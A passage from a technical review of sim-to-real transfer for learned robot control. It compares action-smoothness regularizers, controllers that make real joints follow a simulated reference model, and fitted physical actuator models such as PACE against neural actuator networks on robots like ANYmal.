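L_spatial ≤ 2 L_temporal

where L_temporal is the average of D and L_spatial is the average squared difference between the earlier commands. For example, if the commands at u and v are 0.2 and 0.4, both states are equally likely, and the next command is 0.3, then L_temporal is 0.01 and L_spatial is 0.02.

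The proof covers only states that can lead to the same next state. Ahn and colleagues expect most nearby states to meet this condition, and their measurements largely support that expectation. Policies trained with the temporal term alone were about as insensitive to noise as several policies trained with explicit spatial terms, except with one algorithm on a lunar landing task.

Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and increases its weight steadily from zero during training. Starting at full strength could stop a policy from finding good behaviour, as Seyde and colleagues found with effort penalties. The results for the simulated ant, trained with SAC, show the benefit:

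| Weight on the temporal term | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| Half strength throughout | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| Full strength throughout | 2,572 | 0.290 |
| Rising from zero to full strength | 4,251 | 0.557 |

The rising weight gave about the same smoothness as a constant half-strength weight, without the constant weight's drop in return. CATS lowered the smoothness score by an average of 63% across five tasks and two learning algorithms. It added about 20% to the training time.

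Ahn and colleagues also trained policies to move a Franka robot arm to a target and hold it there. In simulation, an ordinary PPO policy stayed within 10 cm of the target in every trial, but on the real arm it did so in 8% of 36 trials. CAPS succeeded in 50% and CATS in 72%. With a 5 cm limit, however, CATS succeeded in 17% and CAPS in none. To isolate the effect of smoothing, the researchers left out reward penalties and randomization. Most engineers would use at least one of these, so the ordinary policy was a weak baseline.

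Another recent method, from Kwak and Hwang's *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), also learns from the path. It trains the network to predict its next command from the previous state, and penalizes the difference between that prediction and the command it gives. The method is called ASAP but is unrelated to the delta-action model of the same name. On a simulated ANYmal crossing rough ground, it lowered the smoothness score by 18% with little change in return. On a simulated Franka arm lifting a cube, it more than halved the score, but the spread in return between runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang think smoothing restricted exploration so much that some runs failed to learn the task properly.

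### Reward, loss or hard limit on a humanoid

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared imposing smoothness through the reward with imposing it through the training loss. They trained policies for an 80 kg XPENG humanoid to copy 176 hours of recorded human movement, including running, kicking and balancing on one leg. One version had smoothness and effort penalties in its reward. The others had neither penalty, but two added a smoothness term to the training loss.

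One of those terms was the temporal term from CAPS. The other, Grad-CAPS, penalizes changes in the rate at which the command changes:

L = ‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖²

Grad-CAPS does not penalize a command that rises by 0.1 at every step, so the robot can still make large, fast movements. A command that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 receives a penalty of 0.16 per step.

The researchers tested the policies in simulation on movements kept out of training. They measured action rate, the average squared change between successive commands, and the share of the command signal's power between 8 and 25 Hz, where jitter appears:

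| Smoothness imposed through | Success, ordinary movements | Success, hard movements | Action rate | Power at 8–25 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| Nothing | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 6.3% |
| CAPS term in the loss | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS term in the loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.7% |

The reward penalties made the hardest movements more difficult to learn. Without any smoothing, the policy succeeded more often, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too jittery for a real robot. Grad-CAPS, which moves smoothness from the reward into the loss, produced a policy almost as smooth as the one trained with reward penalties and kept about 45% of the improvement on hard movements. Some of that improvement may have come from dropping the effort penalties rather than from this change.

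Jiang and colleagues then combined several specialized policies into one and trained it further. This final policy succeeded on 94.89% of the hard movements, but its action rate was 1.03, nearly twice that of the version with reward penalties. It also produced a slow sway in some movements, which increasing the weight on the smoothness terms did not stop. These terms barely penalize a 1 Hz sway because, at 50 commands a second, it changes the command per step by at most 6% of the change in a full reversal of the same amplitude. They have not yet published systematic tests on the real robot.

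A designer can also set a hard limit on how fast commands may change. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, object that a reward penalty lets the policy accept jerky motion whenever the task pays enough for it. The right weight can also change with the terrain. They set limits in physical units for a Unitree G1 humanoid, with much stricter values for the arms than for the legs, because the legs need to react quickly to uneven ground:

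| Limit | Arms | Legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Change in command (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
| Joint torque (N m) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint speed (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |

During training, the simulator may end an episode once a joint reaches 70% of a limit. This becomes more likely as the joint approaches the limit, and more likely still if it exceeds it. The policy loses all later reward when an episode ends, so it learns to stay away from the limits. Unlike a filter, the limits do not prevent a fast command on the real robot.

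In simulation, the arms' action rate was 0.65, compared with 1.72 for a policy with several smoothness penalties in its reward and 1.76 for LCP. LCP's leg actions were less smooth than those of the policy with reward penalties, at 8.75 against 5.92. The same limits worked on the real G1 over grass, gravel and slopes, and while it carried a load it had not trained with. The robot's arm commands changed 2.5 times more slowly than with reward penalties. Choosing the limits still took some work, since Panchal and colleagues based them on measurements of an existing walking policy.

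### Smoothing and the underlying fault

Critics can argue that smoothing makes the policy less capable without fixing the inaccurate simulated motor. Smoothing does often reduce capability. The drone's tracking error increased, and *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports that strong CAPS smoothing reduced a robot arm's success on a simulated assembly task to 73.3%. CATS and the redesigned drone reward show that the loss in performance can be much smaller, but a task that depends on sudden corrections will always limit how smooth a good policy can be.

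The first part is less convincing when delay causes the shaking. In the earlier PD example, the joint with lower gains tolerated about twice as much delay as the stiffer one. A policy that reacts less strongly to its readings likewise has lower gains, so limiting its sensitivity can remove a cause of the shaking. Filters, however, add delay as well as weakening fast commands, so a badly chosen filter can make the shaking worse.

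Smoothing does little to make up for missing torque limits. Smooth commands, like abrupt ones, can exceed the torque that a fast-moving motor can produce. Panchal and colleagues limit torque and speed separately, which would still allow maximum torque at maximum speed. A torque-speed envelope would solve this, but it requires motor data.

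## The case for making the real joint match the simulated one

Engineers can keep the simulator simple and give each real joint a controller that makes the joint move like the simulated one. A team from Kyoto University and the ATR laboratories proposed this in July 2026, in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*. They argue that motor models, actuator networks and randomization tie a policy to one robot's hardware, so engineers must repeat the work when motors wear out or when the policy is used on another robot. With actuator reality shaping, engineers would adjust only the joint controllers. The team compares these controllers to device drivers, the software that lets one program work with many makes of printer.

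### The reference model

Every simulated joint follows one equation:

I θ̈ = Kp (θ_target − θ) − D θ̇ + f

Here I is the joint's inertia, Kp its stiffness, D its damping and f any external torque, such as that from ground contact. This is the ideal actuator model with the inertia written in, and the team calls it the reference model.

The reference chosen for the robot arm's motor has an inertia of 0.1 kg m², a stiffness of 30 N m/rad and a damping of 3.46 N m s/rad. Its natural frequency, at which the joint would swing without damping, is √(Kp/I)/2π, or 2.8 Hz. The damping is just enough to prevent overshoot. After a sudden change of target, the joint covers 95% of the distance in 0.27 seconds. The humanoid's reference has a natural frequency of 5 Hz and takes 0.15 seconds.

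The policy learns to choose target angles for joints that obey this equation exactly. On the robot, it sends the same targets to the joint controllers.

### Feedforward and feedback

An ordinary servo controller moves the joint to its target as directly as it can. But the policy has learned to expect the reference model's lag, so a joint that arrives early is as wrong as one that arrives late. The new controller instead calculates where the simulated joint would be and steers the real one there:

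u = (F/P̂) r + K (F r − y)

Here u is the control signal, r is the target and y is the measured angle. F is the reference model's response, so F r is the simulated joint's position. P̂ is a simple model of the real motor, and K is a PID controller.

The feedforward term, (F/P̂) r, is the torque that would move the modelled motor along the simulated path. It acts before any error appears. The feedback term corrects the remaining difference between the real and simulated positions. If the real motor P differs from its model by a fraction Δ, and a disturbance d such as friction acts on it, the result is

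y = (1 + Δ/(1 + PK)) F r + (P/(1 + PK)) d

For example, if the motor responds 20% more strongly than its model and PK is 9, the joint's motion is off by only 2%. The same feedback reduces the effect of friction tenfold.

An optional disturbance observer compares the commanded torque with the torque the measured motion should have needed, treats the difference as friction or load, and cancels it. All of this runs 500 times a second on the motor driver.

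The motor model needs only a torque constant, an inertia and a damping value, which the team fitted to the free swing of a pendulum. The method still uses some hardware data, though far less than an actuator network does.

### Tests on one joint and an arm

The motors' gear ratios are 99 in the arm and 502 in the humanoid, high enough that the ideal model normally describes these joints poorly.

On a single-joint test rig, the target angle swung 20 degrees either way every 2.5 seconds. On the seven-joint arm, a policy trained on the reference model moved the hand along a figure of eight. The team measured the average difference from the simulated motion over five runs:

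| Joint controller | Joint angle (rad) | Joint speed (rad/s) | Hand position (mm) | Hand speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 0.049 | 3.6 | 37 | 0.61 |
| Hand-tuned PD | 0.033 | 0.17 | 4.7 | 0.065 |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.0026 | 0.013 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| The same with disturbance observer | 0.0018 | 0.032 | 1.3 | 0.018 |

The full method brought the arm 28 times closer to the simulation than the factory controller did, and 3.6 times closer than the PD controller.

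The single-joint result is less impressive than it looks, because the baselines tracked the target rather than the reference. With the settings listed for this motor, a controller that followed the target perfectly would differ from the reference by 0.063 rad on average, more than either baseline did. A fairer test would have given the PD controller the reference's position as its target. The factory controller's speed error is also suspiciously large, since the commanded movement never exceeds 0.9 rad/s. That controller may have been jerking the joint or been badly set up.

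On the arm, the team also tried a delta-action model, which learns a correction to a policy's commands. The corrections were larger than the commands themselves and destabilized training in simulation. The real arm did little better than with the factory controller. This is weak evidence against delta-action models, because the team trained theirs to predict only a single step of 1/60 second, far shorter than the replays Fey and colleagues used for their torque correction.

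### The wheeled robot and the humanoid

The team then used the controllers on a 31-joint robot with wheels on three of its four limbs, which climbed a slope, and on a 22-joint humanoid, which walked forward. They report no measurements or baselines for either robot, so these trials show only that the method can work.

These policies trained on a range of joint stiffnesses, not on the reference alone. The wheeled robot's listed training settings vary joint stiffness between 0.3 and 3 times its normal value. The humanoid's vary it from 80 to 500 N m/rad, which excludes the reference's stiffness of 50. Some of the humanoid's success may therefore come from randomization.

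Contact can also make the real and simulated joints move differently during walking. In simulation, a steady outside torque of 3 N m pushes the arm's joint 0.1 rad away from its target. The real controller counteracts the same torque as a disturbance, so the real joint yields less. The humanoid's disturbance observer responds only below about 1.6 Hz, so it would not counteract most of a brief foot impact, but slower loads could still cause a mismatch.

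### Learned and adaptive versions

Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026) account explicitly for outside forces in *TAM*, which uses a neural network to correct the torques of a Franka robot arm 1,000 times a second. A second network summarizes up to 12 seconds of the arm's recent motion, which reflects how its friction and load differ from the ideal. They trained both networks in simulation, on arms with random friction, masses and outside forces. The training target was the torque that would make the altered arm react to each outside force as the ideal arm would.

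They trained or designed three controllers for the ideal arm, without randomizing the robot, and ran them on the real one:

| Task | Ideal simulation | Real arm, uncorrected | Real arm, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | 84.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Flipping a cube | 73.5% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Rolling a ball to targets (goals in 15 s) | 15.9 | 8.8 | 13.6 |

This is better evidence for the general approach than the humanoid demonstration, because the same correction worked under three unrelated controllers. It also moves randomization out of the policy, which randomization can make cautious, and into the correction. But the correction needs time to adapt: after a sudden change to a simulated arm, the version used on the real robot took 4.6 seconds to recover, which would be too long for a walking robot about to fall.

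The idea also comes from adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own gains as it runs. In *MRAC-RL*, Guha and Annaswamy (2020) ran the policy on a simulated pendulum while an adaptive controller made the true pendulum follow it. They proved that the difference between the two pendulums' motions shrinks to zero if both systems obey equations of the same form and the signals stay bounded. Their equations contain no delay. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) describes a related controller that estimates how the real system differs from the training model and compensates for it.

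### Why the reference must be slower than the hardware

To follow a reference perfectly, a controller has to invert the motor by computing the command that produces the desired motion. As Schuster explains in *Multivariable Robust Control* (2025), a set of lecture notes, this is impossible if the motor has a delay, because the controller would need to know future targets. A factory robot repeating a planned path may know them, but a policy chooses each target only when it acts. Limits on the motor's input also prevent perfect tracking when the reference requires a command beyond those limits.

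Suppose a joint has an inertia of 0.1 kg m² and a motor limited to 30 N m, whose torque lags its command with a time constant of 10 ms. Its bandwidth is about 16 Hz. The target swings 0.1 rad either way at the reference's natural frequency, so a reference with just enough damping to avoid overshoot moves half as far. The table shows what the real motor must do to match it, and how late a 7.5 ms delay would make it:

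| Natural frequency of reference | Torque needed (N m) | Command needed to overcome lag (N m) | Lateness from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Hz | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8° |
| 10 Hz | 20 | 23 | 27° |
| 20 Hz | 79 | 127 | 54° |

The motor can match the 3 Hz reference and, apart from the delay, the 10 Hz one. The 20 Hz reference exceeds the motor's bandwidth and needs a command of more than four times the torque limit. The controller would switch between +30 and −30 N m, and the joint would still move at most about 30% as far as in simulation. A reference that is too fast for the motor can therefore cause the bang-bang control that designers hope to avoid.

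Stronger feedback doesn't solve this. Schuster gives an approximate rule that the crossover frequency, in radians per second, must stay below 1 divided by the delay. A 7.5 ms delay inside the control loop limits the crossover frequency to about 21 Hz, and Mini Pupper 2's 76 ms delay would limit it to about 2 Hz. Running the controller at the joint avoids the communication delay for feedback, but the policy's targets still arrive late, so the simulator has to include that part of the delay.

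Another option is to adjust the reference as the robot moves. *Real-Time Reference Shaping for Servo Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested in simulation, that keeps planned motion within a motor's limits and can run nearly 100,000 times a second. If a robot used it under a learned policy, the training simulator would have to make the same adjustments, or the real joint would again differ from the simulated one.

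### Low gear ratios

Engineers can also build joints that are close to ideal. The MIT Cheetah, an electric quadruped, has large motors with a gear ratio of only 5.8. In *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, Wensing, Wang and colleagues measured a bandwidth of 400 Hz for the motor current and about 104 Hz for the force at the foot. Flexing in the leg accounts for the difference. StarlETH, a quadruped with series elastic joints, had a reported torque bandwidth of 9 Hz.

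In their simplified model, the leg's bandwidth was about 80 Hz with a rigid drive, and adding a spring like StarlETH's reduced it to 13.5 Hz. They argue that a controller can exceed such a mechanical limit only with extra effort and an accurate model. The same limit would apply to actuator reality shaping on a robot like ANYmal.

In *Berkeley Humanoid*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a 16 kg robot designed to behave like its simulation. It has gear ratios of 9, no springs, a torque bandwidth of 1 kHz and a communication delay of 0.5 to 2 ms. They simulated each motor as a torque source with no delay. A policy that received only the latest sensor readings, trained with a little domain randomization, walked hundreds of metres outdoors and hopped on one leg. They did not compare the robot with one built differently, so the result shows that an ideal actuator model can be good enough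 but not how much the hardware helped.

The main drawback of low gearing is heat. Halving the gear ratio doubles the torque the motor must produce for the same joint torque, which roughly quadruples the heat in its windings. The motor needs a larger diameter to compensate. Without any gears, one motor for the Cheetah would have been 76 cm across.

### Low joint gains

A designer who can't change the motors can often still lower the PD gains. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) tested this on the quadruped Laikago in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*. Their policies transferred to the real robot without randomization at a stiffness of 40 N m/rad, but at 160 N m/rad, trotting policies failed on the robot even when trained with random masses, gains and delays.

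The low-gain joints stayed far from their targets, so the policy was in effect commanding torque. The high-gain joints followed their targets closely and moved stiffly. The robot sometimes kicked its feet backwards when they touched the ground later than expected. Delay is an unlikely cause, because Laikago's delay was under 4 ms and the high-gain policies tolerated about 17 ms in simulation, as much as the low-gain ones.

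Many designers now choose gains from a natural frequency f and damping ratio ζ:

Kp = I (2πf)², Kd = 2 I ζ (2πf)

Published natural frequencies vary partly because designers include different inertias in the calculation. *BeyondMimic* (2025), whose training code the Kyoto team reused for its humanoid, uses 10 Hz and a damping ratio of 2, but includes only the motor's inertia. For the G1 motor described earlier, with an inertia of 0.01 kg m², this gives a stiffness of 39 N m/rad. If the leg raises the total inertia to 0.1 kg m², the true natural frequency is 3.2 Hz and the damping ratio is 0.63. This frequency falls within the 2 to 5 Hz range that *Push the Limit* (2026) uses for the legs and waist of a sprinting humanoid, together with random delays of up to 20 ms.

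The humanoid Themis needed even lower gains. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) includes the limbs' inertia and uses only 1 to 2 Hz, which avoided severe chattering at the hips and knees. Themis's low gear ratios alone don't make its joints ideal, because stiffer gains can excite flexibility in the actuators that the simulator leaves out.

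### Access, tuning and lost speed

Actuator reality shaping needs access to the motor driver, and Son and colleagues' correction needs a robot that accepts torque commands. Liao and colleagues note that most companies' humanoids are either unavailable to researchers or closed to low-level changes, but the Kyoto team built its own robots.

Each type of motor also needs tuning. The published settings for one motor include three motor constants, six PID gains and two response speeds, and most differ greatly between the arm and the humanoid. An engineer who replaces a motor can keep the policy but may have to find these values again. The simple reference assumes constant inertia. This is reasonable with high gear ratios, but with low ones the joint's inertia changes noticeably with the robot's pose.

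Some teams combine this approach with measurement. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes an industrial humanoid whose controller makes its harmonic-drive joints behave like soft PD joints. The researchers still measured the joints' friction, damping, delay and inertia for the simulator.

The loss of speed is harder to avoid, because the robot must be able to follow a fixed reference in the worst conditions it will meet. mjlab's example motor can produce 25 N m at low speed but only 10 N m at 24 rad/s. A reference the motor can follow at both speeds uses at most 10 N m, which leaves 60% of the torque available at low speed unused. Adding the torque-speed envelope to the simulator would recover that torque, but the designer would then need the motor data the method was meant to make unnecessary.

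## Neural networks compared with a few fitted parameters

Motor data can be quick to collect. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a simulator to ANYmal using about 20 seconds of recorded joint motion, without torque sensors, then trained a policy in it that walked on the real robot. Their model describes each joint with four parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues had used a neural network with about 2,400 weights for an earlier ANYmal because their hand-built model of the robot's series elastic joints did not work. Researchers now disagree about whether a complicated actuator needs such a network or only a few well-chosen physical parameters.

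### How PACE fits a simulated joint

Bjelonic and colleagues call their method PACE, for Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution. It keeps the PD formula and adds some of what the ideal actuator model leaves out:

I q̈ = Kp (q* − q + b) − Kd q̇ − d q̇ − friction

Here I is the armature inertia and d is the viscous damping, a resistance that grows with speed. The friction is a constant torque that opposes motion, and the bias b corrects a constant error in the measured angle. The physics engine adds the leg's own weight and inertia. Each joint has its own inertia, damping, friction and bias, and one delay applies to all the robot's commands, so a robot with n joints has 4n + 1 unknowns, or 49 for ANYmal.

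To record data, the researchers fix the robot's body in the air and let the legs swing freely. Every joint's target follows a chirp, a wave whose frequency gradually rises. On ANYmal the chirp only went from 0.1 to 2 Hz, because the suspended structure could not take faster motion. The legs move symmetrically so that their forces on the body cancel out.

Data from a standing robot would be less useful because the contact forces are unknown and the joints have to move the body as well as the legs. The researchers estimate that the body adds 10 to 100 times as much inertia as the leg and motor, which makes the motor's own contribution hard to detect.

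The fit repeats three steps:

1. Simulate 4,096 copies of the robot, each with different parameters, and replay the recorded targets in all of them.
2. Score each copy by the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real ones.
3. Draw new parameters near those of the best copies.

The search program, CMA-ES, also estimates which parameter changes tend to improve the score together. A fit takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card, so almost all of the work is computation.

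### Why the fit leaves out the PD gains

Joint angles alone aren't enough to fit the gains Kp and Kd along with the inertia. This is inconvenient because many manufacturers don't publish the gains in standard units. Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² and a stiffness of 85 N m/rad is at rest, 0.1 rad from its target. The torque is 8.5 N m and the joint accelerates at 85 rad/s². If both the inertia and the stiffness double, the torque is 17 N m and the acceleration is still 85 rad/s². If the damping, friction and Kd double too, the whole motion stays the same, as long as the motor stays within its torque limit. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore take the gains as known and fit the other parameters.

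A known load can remove this ambiguity. Kovalev and colleagues fitted the gains and the armature inertia together, and 25 runs from different starting points all gave a stiffness of 3.68 N m/rad to within about 0.01. The results probably agreed because the motor was swinging a bar of known mass and size, whose inertia can't change along with the fitted values. For MiNI-Q, a 270 g quadruped, *Around the World* (2026) describes a compromise that fits the stiffness but keeps it close to the value in the firmware.

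### Where the ideal model goes wrong

Bjelonic and colleagues tested whether the ideal model fails because of the motor's electronics or because of the rest of the robot. They took a single hip drive from Tytan, let the motor spin freely, and commanded a current that oscillated at 1 to 1,250 Hz. This test gave the 346 Hz bandwidth mentioned earlier. At 50 Hz, twice the fastest oscillation that a 50 Hz policy can command, the motor still produced about 89% of the commanded amplitude. The communication delay in this setup was only microseconds, compared with 7.5 ms on the complete robot.

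At the policy's frequencies, Tytan's electronics therefore come close to an ideal torque source. The important errors must come from friction, inertia and communication. This result may not hold at higher currents or speeds, because the test used only 2 A, while the drive accepts up to 32 A, and a motor has less voltage to spare at high speed. The researchers also didn't repeat the test on ANYmal, whose drives allow only limited low-level access.

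They next checked whether the fitted inertia matched the drive's physical inertia by attaching a weight at known distances. The fitted value was within 2% of the calculated inertia for the bare drive and within 15% with the weight attached. Switching on the firmware's compensation for friction and cogging, the tendency of a motor to settle at certain angles, raised the fitted inertia by 0.0081 kg m², about half of the drive's own 0.0165 kg m². The recordings are therefore valid only if they are made with the firmware settings that the robot will use when it walks.

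On the complete robot, the parameters were harder to interpret. For one hip joint, the fit gave an armature inertia of 0.106 kg m², about four times the expected 0.025. Bjelonic and colleagues traced part of the difference to Tytan's design files. They let the thigh swing as a pendulum and measured an inertia of 0.079 kg m² about its centre of mass, against 0.023 in the files. The centre of mass was also farther from the hip than in the files. Together, these errors leave out about 0.077 kg m² of inertia at the hip. Adding this to the expected 0.025 gives 0.102, close to the fitted 0.106, although the pendulum measurement is uncertain by about 0.03.

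So most of Tytan's fitted "motor" inertia at that joint is probably a correction for a leg that was too light in the simulator. PACE can compensate for errors outside the motor in this way, but an error corrected in the wrong place may reappear when the robot moves differently. And when a policy works with PACE and fails without it, the motor model may not be the only reason.

For ANYmal, the main correction was damping. With the researchers' gains of 85 N m/rad and 0.6 N m s/rad, and an assumed total inertia of 0.1 kg m², an ideal joint overshoots a new target by 72% and keeps swinging for about a second. Adding the fitted damping of about 5 N m s/rad removes nearly all the overshoot. A policy trained on the ideal joint would time its steps for legs that swing far more freely than the real ones.

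### Three simulators for one ANYmal

The two ANYmal policies that walked in the test described earlier were trained in simulators with different actuator models, one with PACE and the other with the LSTM actuator network from ANYbotics. The third policy was trained in a simulator with no actuator model. Bjelonic and colleagues did not randomize the robot's dynamics during training, so nothing else made up for a poor actuator model. They also replayed a chirp on the suspended robot and in each simulator.

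| Actuator model | Legs swinging in the air | Walking forward at a commanded 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | Far from the real motion | Lost its gait within about 3 s |
| ANYbotics network | Similar to the real motion, with a bias of about 5° at one hip joint | About 0.85 m/s |
| PACE | Closest to the real motion | About 0.85 m/s |

The policy trained without an actuator model was also unreliable when walking sideways. This is good evidence that the simulator needed some correction and that 49 numbers were enough for walking, but weaker evidence that PACE is better than the network.

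At a stiffness of 85 N m/rad, a bias of 5° corresponds to 7.4 N m, which is not trivial. A badly calibrated angle sensor would account for little of it, because PACE's own bias for that joint was only 1.3°. Yet the two policies walked at the same average speed, with similar joint movements. Either the policy's feedback corrected for the bias or the network was more accurate on the ground than in the air. The second explanation is plausible because PACE was fitted to data from legs swinging in the air, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues trained their network on data from feet that kept touching the ground. If ANYbotics trained its network on similar data, the in-air test favoured PACE.

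PACE's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they did not know exactly what data ANYbotics had used. They suspect it was more than the four minutes used for the 2019 network. They did have experience with networks, since Marco Hutter worked on both PACE and the 2019 network. If their guess about the data is right, PACE matched the ANYbotics network's walking speed with less than a tenth as much data and without torque measurements.

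The result is surprising because PACE doesn't model ANYmal's springs, which Hwangbo and colleagues suspected had made their analytical model fail. Several differences may explain PACE's success. An automatic search over the whole robot may find better constants than a week of hand-tuning. The newer ANYmal also has stronger joints, with a torque limit of 89 N m instead of 40. And walking at 1 m/s may rarely require the large, fast torque changes that depend most on the spring. Bjelonic and colleagues plan to extend PACE to model springs and other flexible parts.

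The slow recordings also leave some doubt about the fitted delay. At 2 Hz, a delay of 7.5 ms shifts the motion by only about 5 degrees of phase, which is easy to confuse with slightly more damping. The fitted delay is also exactly three periods of the robot's 400 Hz control loop, so it may be the true delay rounded to the nearest whole step.

PACE has a practical advantage when engineers change the gains. Parameters fitted to Tytan at a stiffness of 60 N m/rad also reproduced its motion at 145 N m/rad, whereas an actuator network that includes the PD controller would need new recordings. For Minimal, a 4 kg quadruped, parameters fitted only to chirps also reproduced sudden random movements. PACE has since worked on at least ten other robots, though mostly without a network for comparison.

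### The battery limit at 3 m/s

Even with PACE, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but 3 m/s on hardware, because the simulator left out the battery's 32 A limit. At the robot's nominal 48 V, that limit caps the total power for all twelve joints and the electronics at about 1.5 kW.

Neither kind of actuator model would have prevented this error. A network that receives one joint's history cannot account for the current the other eleven draw, and PACE has no parameter for the battery. More recordings of individual joints would not help, but a simulator could limit the robot's total power, as the one for Spot's backflips did.

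ANYmal also walked 4.1 km on one battery charge with PACE, but that policy's reward penalized energy losses directly. The older results it is compared with came from policies trained with different rewards, and some came from an older robot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actuator model.

### Fitting through a differentiable simulator

PACE's search receives only a score for each guess. Kovalev and colleagues instead used a differentiable simulator, which also calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. A fitting program can use this to improve thousands of parameters at once, so it can fit neural networks as well as physical models.

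The researchers compared the two on a motor with a gear ratio of 210, attached to the bar described earlier. They trained the models on 40-second recordings of commands and joint motion, then tested how well the models reproduced a separate 10-second recording. For comparison, they also trained a network on torques measured on a test stand.

| Actuator model | Adjustable values | Average angle error (thousandths of a radian) |
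|---|---|---|
| Network trained on test-stand torques | 8,705 | 14.20 |
| Physical model, evolutionary search | 3 | 8.73 |
| Physical model, differentiable simulator | 3 | 8.73 |
| Network, differentiable simulator | 1,217 | 7.54 |
| Network that corrects the commands | 1,217 | 7.17 |
| Best torque chosen separately for each moment | One per time step | 2.86 |

The physical model had only a stiffness, a damping gain and an armature inertia. In the last row, the program chose the torques after seeing the motion, so the result is not a prediction. It shows roughly how much of the error a perfect actuator model could remove, and none of the real models removed that much.

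The test-stand network did worst even though it was the only model trained on measured torque. Its data covered only steady speeds, while the test involved rapid changes. The stand had also repeatedly damaged motor shafts at braking torques above 7 to 8 N m, so the researchers stopped at 5 to 6 N m and collected little data on slow motion under heavy load. They acknowledge that this gap probably biased the comparison. The result therefore shows the risk of training on incomplete data and is not evidence against torque sensors.

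The network trained on motion had 14% less error than the three-parameter model, but the gain is small in absolute terms. With the fitted stiffness, the difference changes the PD torque by less than 0.005 N m. The network was also more sensitive to the length of the simulated segments used in training. When the researchers varied that length from one to four time steps, the network's error reached 25.5 thousandths of a radian at two steps and fell to 7.0 at four, while the physical model's error stayed between 8.7 and 9.5. But this network received no past readings, so it could not represent delay or friction that depends on earlier motion. A network like the one from 2019 might have done better.

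Differentiable simulation gave no advantage for the three-parameter model, which took about 1.4 minutes to fit with or without it. It did save time with neural networks, since the actuator network trained in two minutes with differentiable simulation, while the network that corrects commands took 46 minutes with reinforcement learning.

Kovalev and colleagues trained a walking policy for the miniPi robot with the physical actuator model but not with a neural-network one, so their experiment can't show which kind of model transfers better. They fitted armature inertia, friction and damping and kept the gains at their defaults. In seven-second runs, the policy trained on the default actuator covered 1.12 m and turned 109° off course, while the policy trained on the fitted actuator covered 1.64 m and turned 27°. At the top commanded speed of 0.4 m/s, the robot should have covered 2.8 m, so even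 the better policy managed only 59% of the distance.

### Actuators that may need a network

The muscle-driven arm PAMY2 is the best example in favor of neural networks. A network modeled it much more accurately than a physical model with 37 parameters. More parameters would not necessarily have helped, because the equations had the wrong form. Schneider and colleagues calculated each muscle's force from its present pressure and length, but the force also depends on how the muscle has been moving. As the researchers gave the network longer histories, its error fell sharply at first and then more slowly.

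The physical model might have fitted better with a longer time constant for the muscles' air pressure. The researchers searched between 2 and 50 ms, and the best value was 50 ms, the upper limit of the range. They did not train a policy with the physical model, so it is unknown how well such a policy would have worked on the real arm.

Complicated physics does not always favour a network, as the hydraulic robot described earlier shows. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* simplifies the equations for oil flow to one equation with four coefficients:

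next torque = k₁ × position error + (1 − k₂) × present torque − k₃ × speed + impact correction

The correction, scaled by k₄, applies only when a load forces the joint against its commanded direction. The researchers, including Jemin Hwangbo, fitted these coefficients and three neural networks to the same 20 seconds of walking. On five later runs, the typical torque error was 7 to 11 N m for the equation and 27 to 58 N m for the networks.

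The networks also failed when the researchers used them to train walking policies. A simulated robot falls many times while it learns, and falls cause impacts that the 20 seconds of walking data hardly covered. The equation handled impacts more reliably because its impact term has the right form even with few examples. But giving every model the same 20 seconds of data favours the equation, which has only four coefficients to fit. Hwangbo's 2019 network was trained on four minutes of deliberately varied motion.

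Whether to use a neural network for cheap servos is disputed. *NeuralActuator* (2026) argues for one because friction, gear play, torque limits and heat make a servo's torque depend on its history as well as its current. But the fits for MiNI-Q and for Kovalev and colleagues' motor, which involved small geared actuators, used only a few constants. Whether such fits are accurate enough depends on the task. Estimating contact forces probably requires a better torque model than slow walking does.

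Dao and Fern provide the most direct evidence on when to use a network instead of fitted constants. Their small networks did better only after they had added a spring that the equations lacked. A designer who knows about such a spring could also add it to the equations. The case for a network is therefore strongest when nobody can describe a joint's missing physics well and there is plenty of varied data for that joint.

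### An experiment that would settle the dispute on ANYmal

ANYmal would suit a decisive test because its joints measure torque, so researchers could check both kinds of model against measured torque. A team with no stake in either method could record ten minutes of swinging, walking, pushes and safe falls. They would fit PACE and an LSTM to the same 20 seconds of that data, the same four minutes, and all ten minutes. They would then add the same battery limit to both simulators and train several policies with each model, at walking speed and near the robot's top speed.

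Researchers would run each policy on the real robot, compare the predicted torques with the measured ones, and record the robot's speed and number of falls. They would need these tests because training may steer each policy towards its own model's errors, which a shared set of recordings would not reveal. They would also need a version of PACE with a fitted spring. If the network were better than ordinary PACE but no better than the version with a spring, ANYmal would have needed one more physical parameter rather than a network. If the network were still better at high speed with the full data set, PACE's equations would be missing something important about the joints, even with the spring.

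## Whether good modelling, randomization or slower control is enough alone

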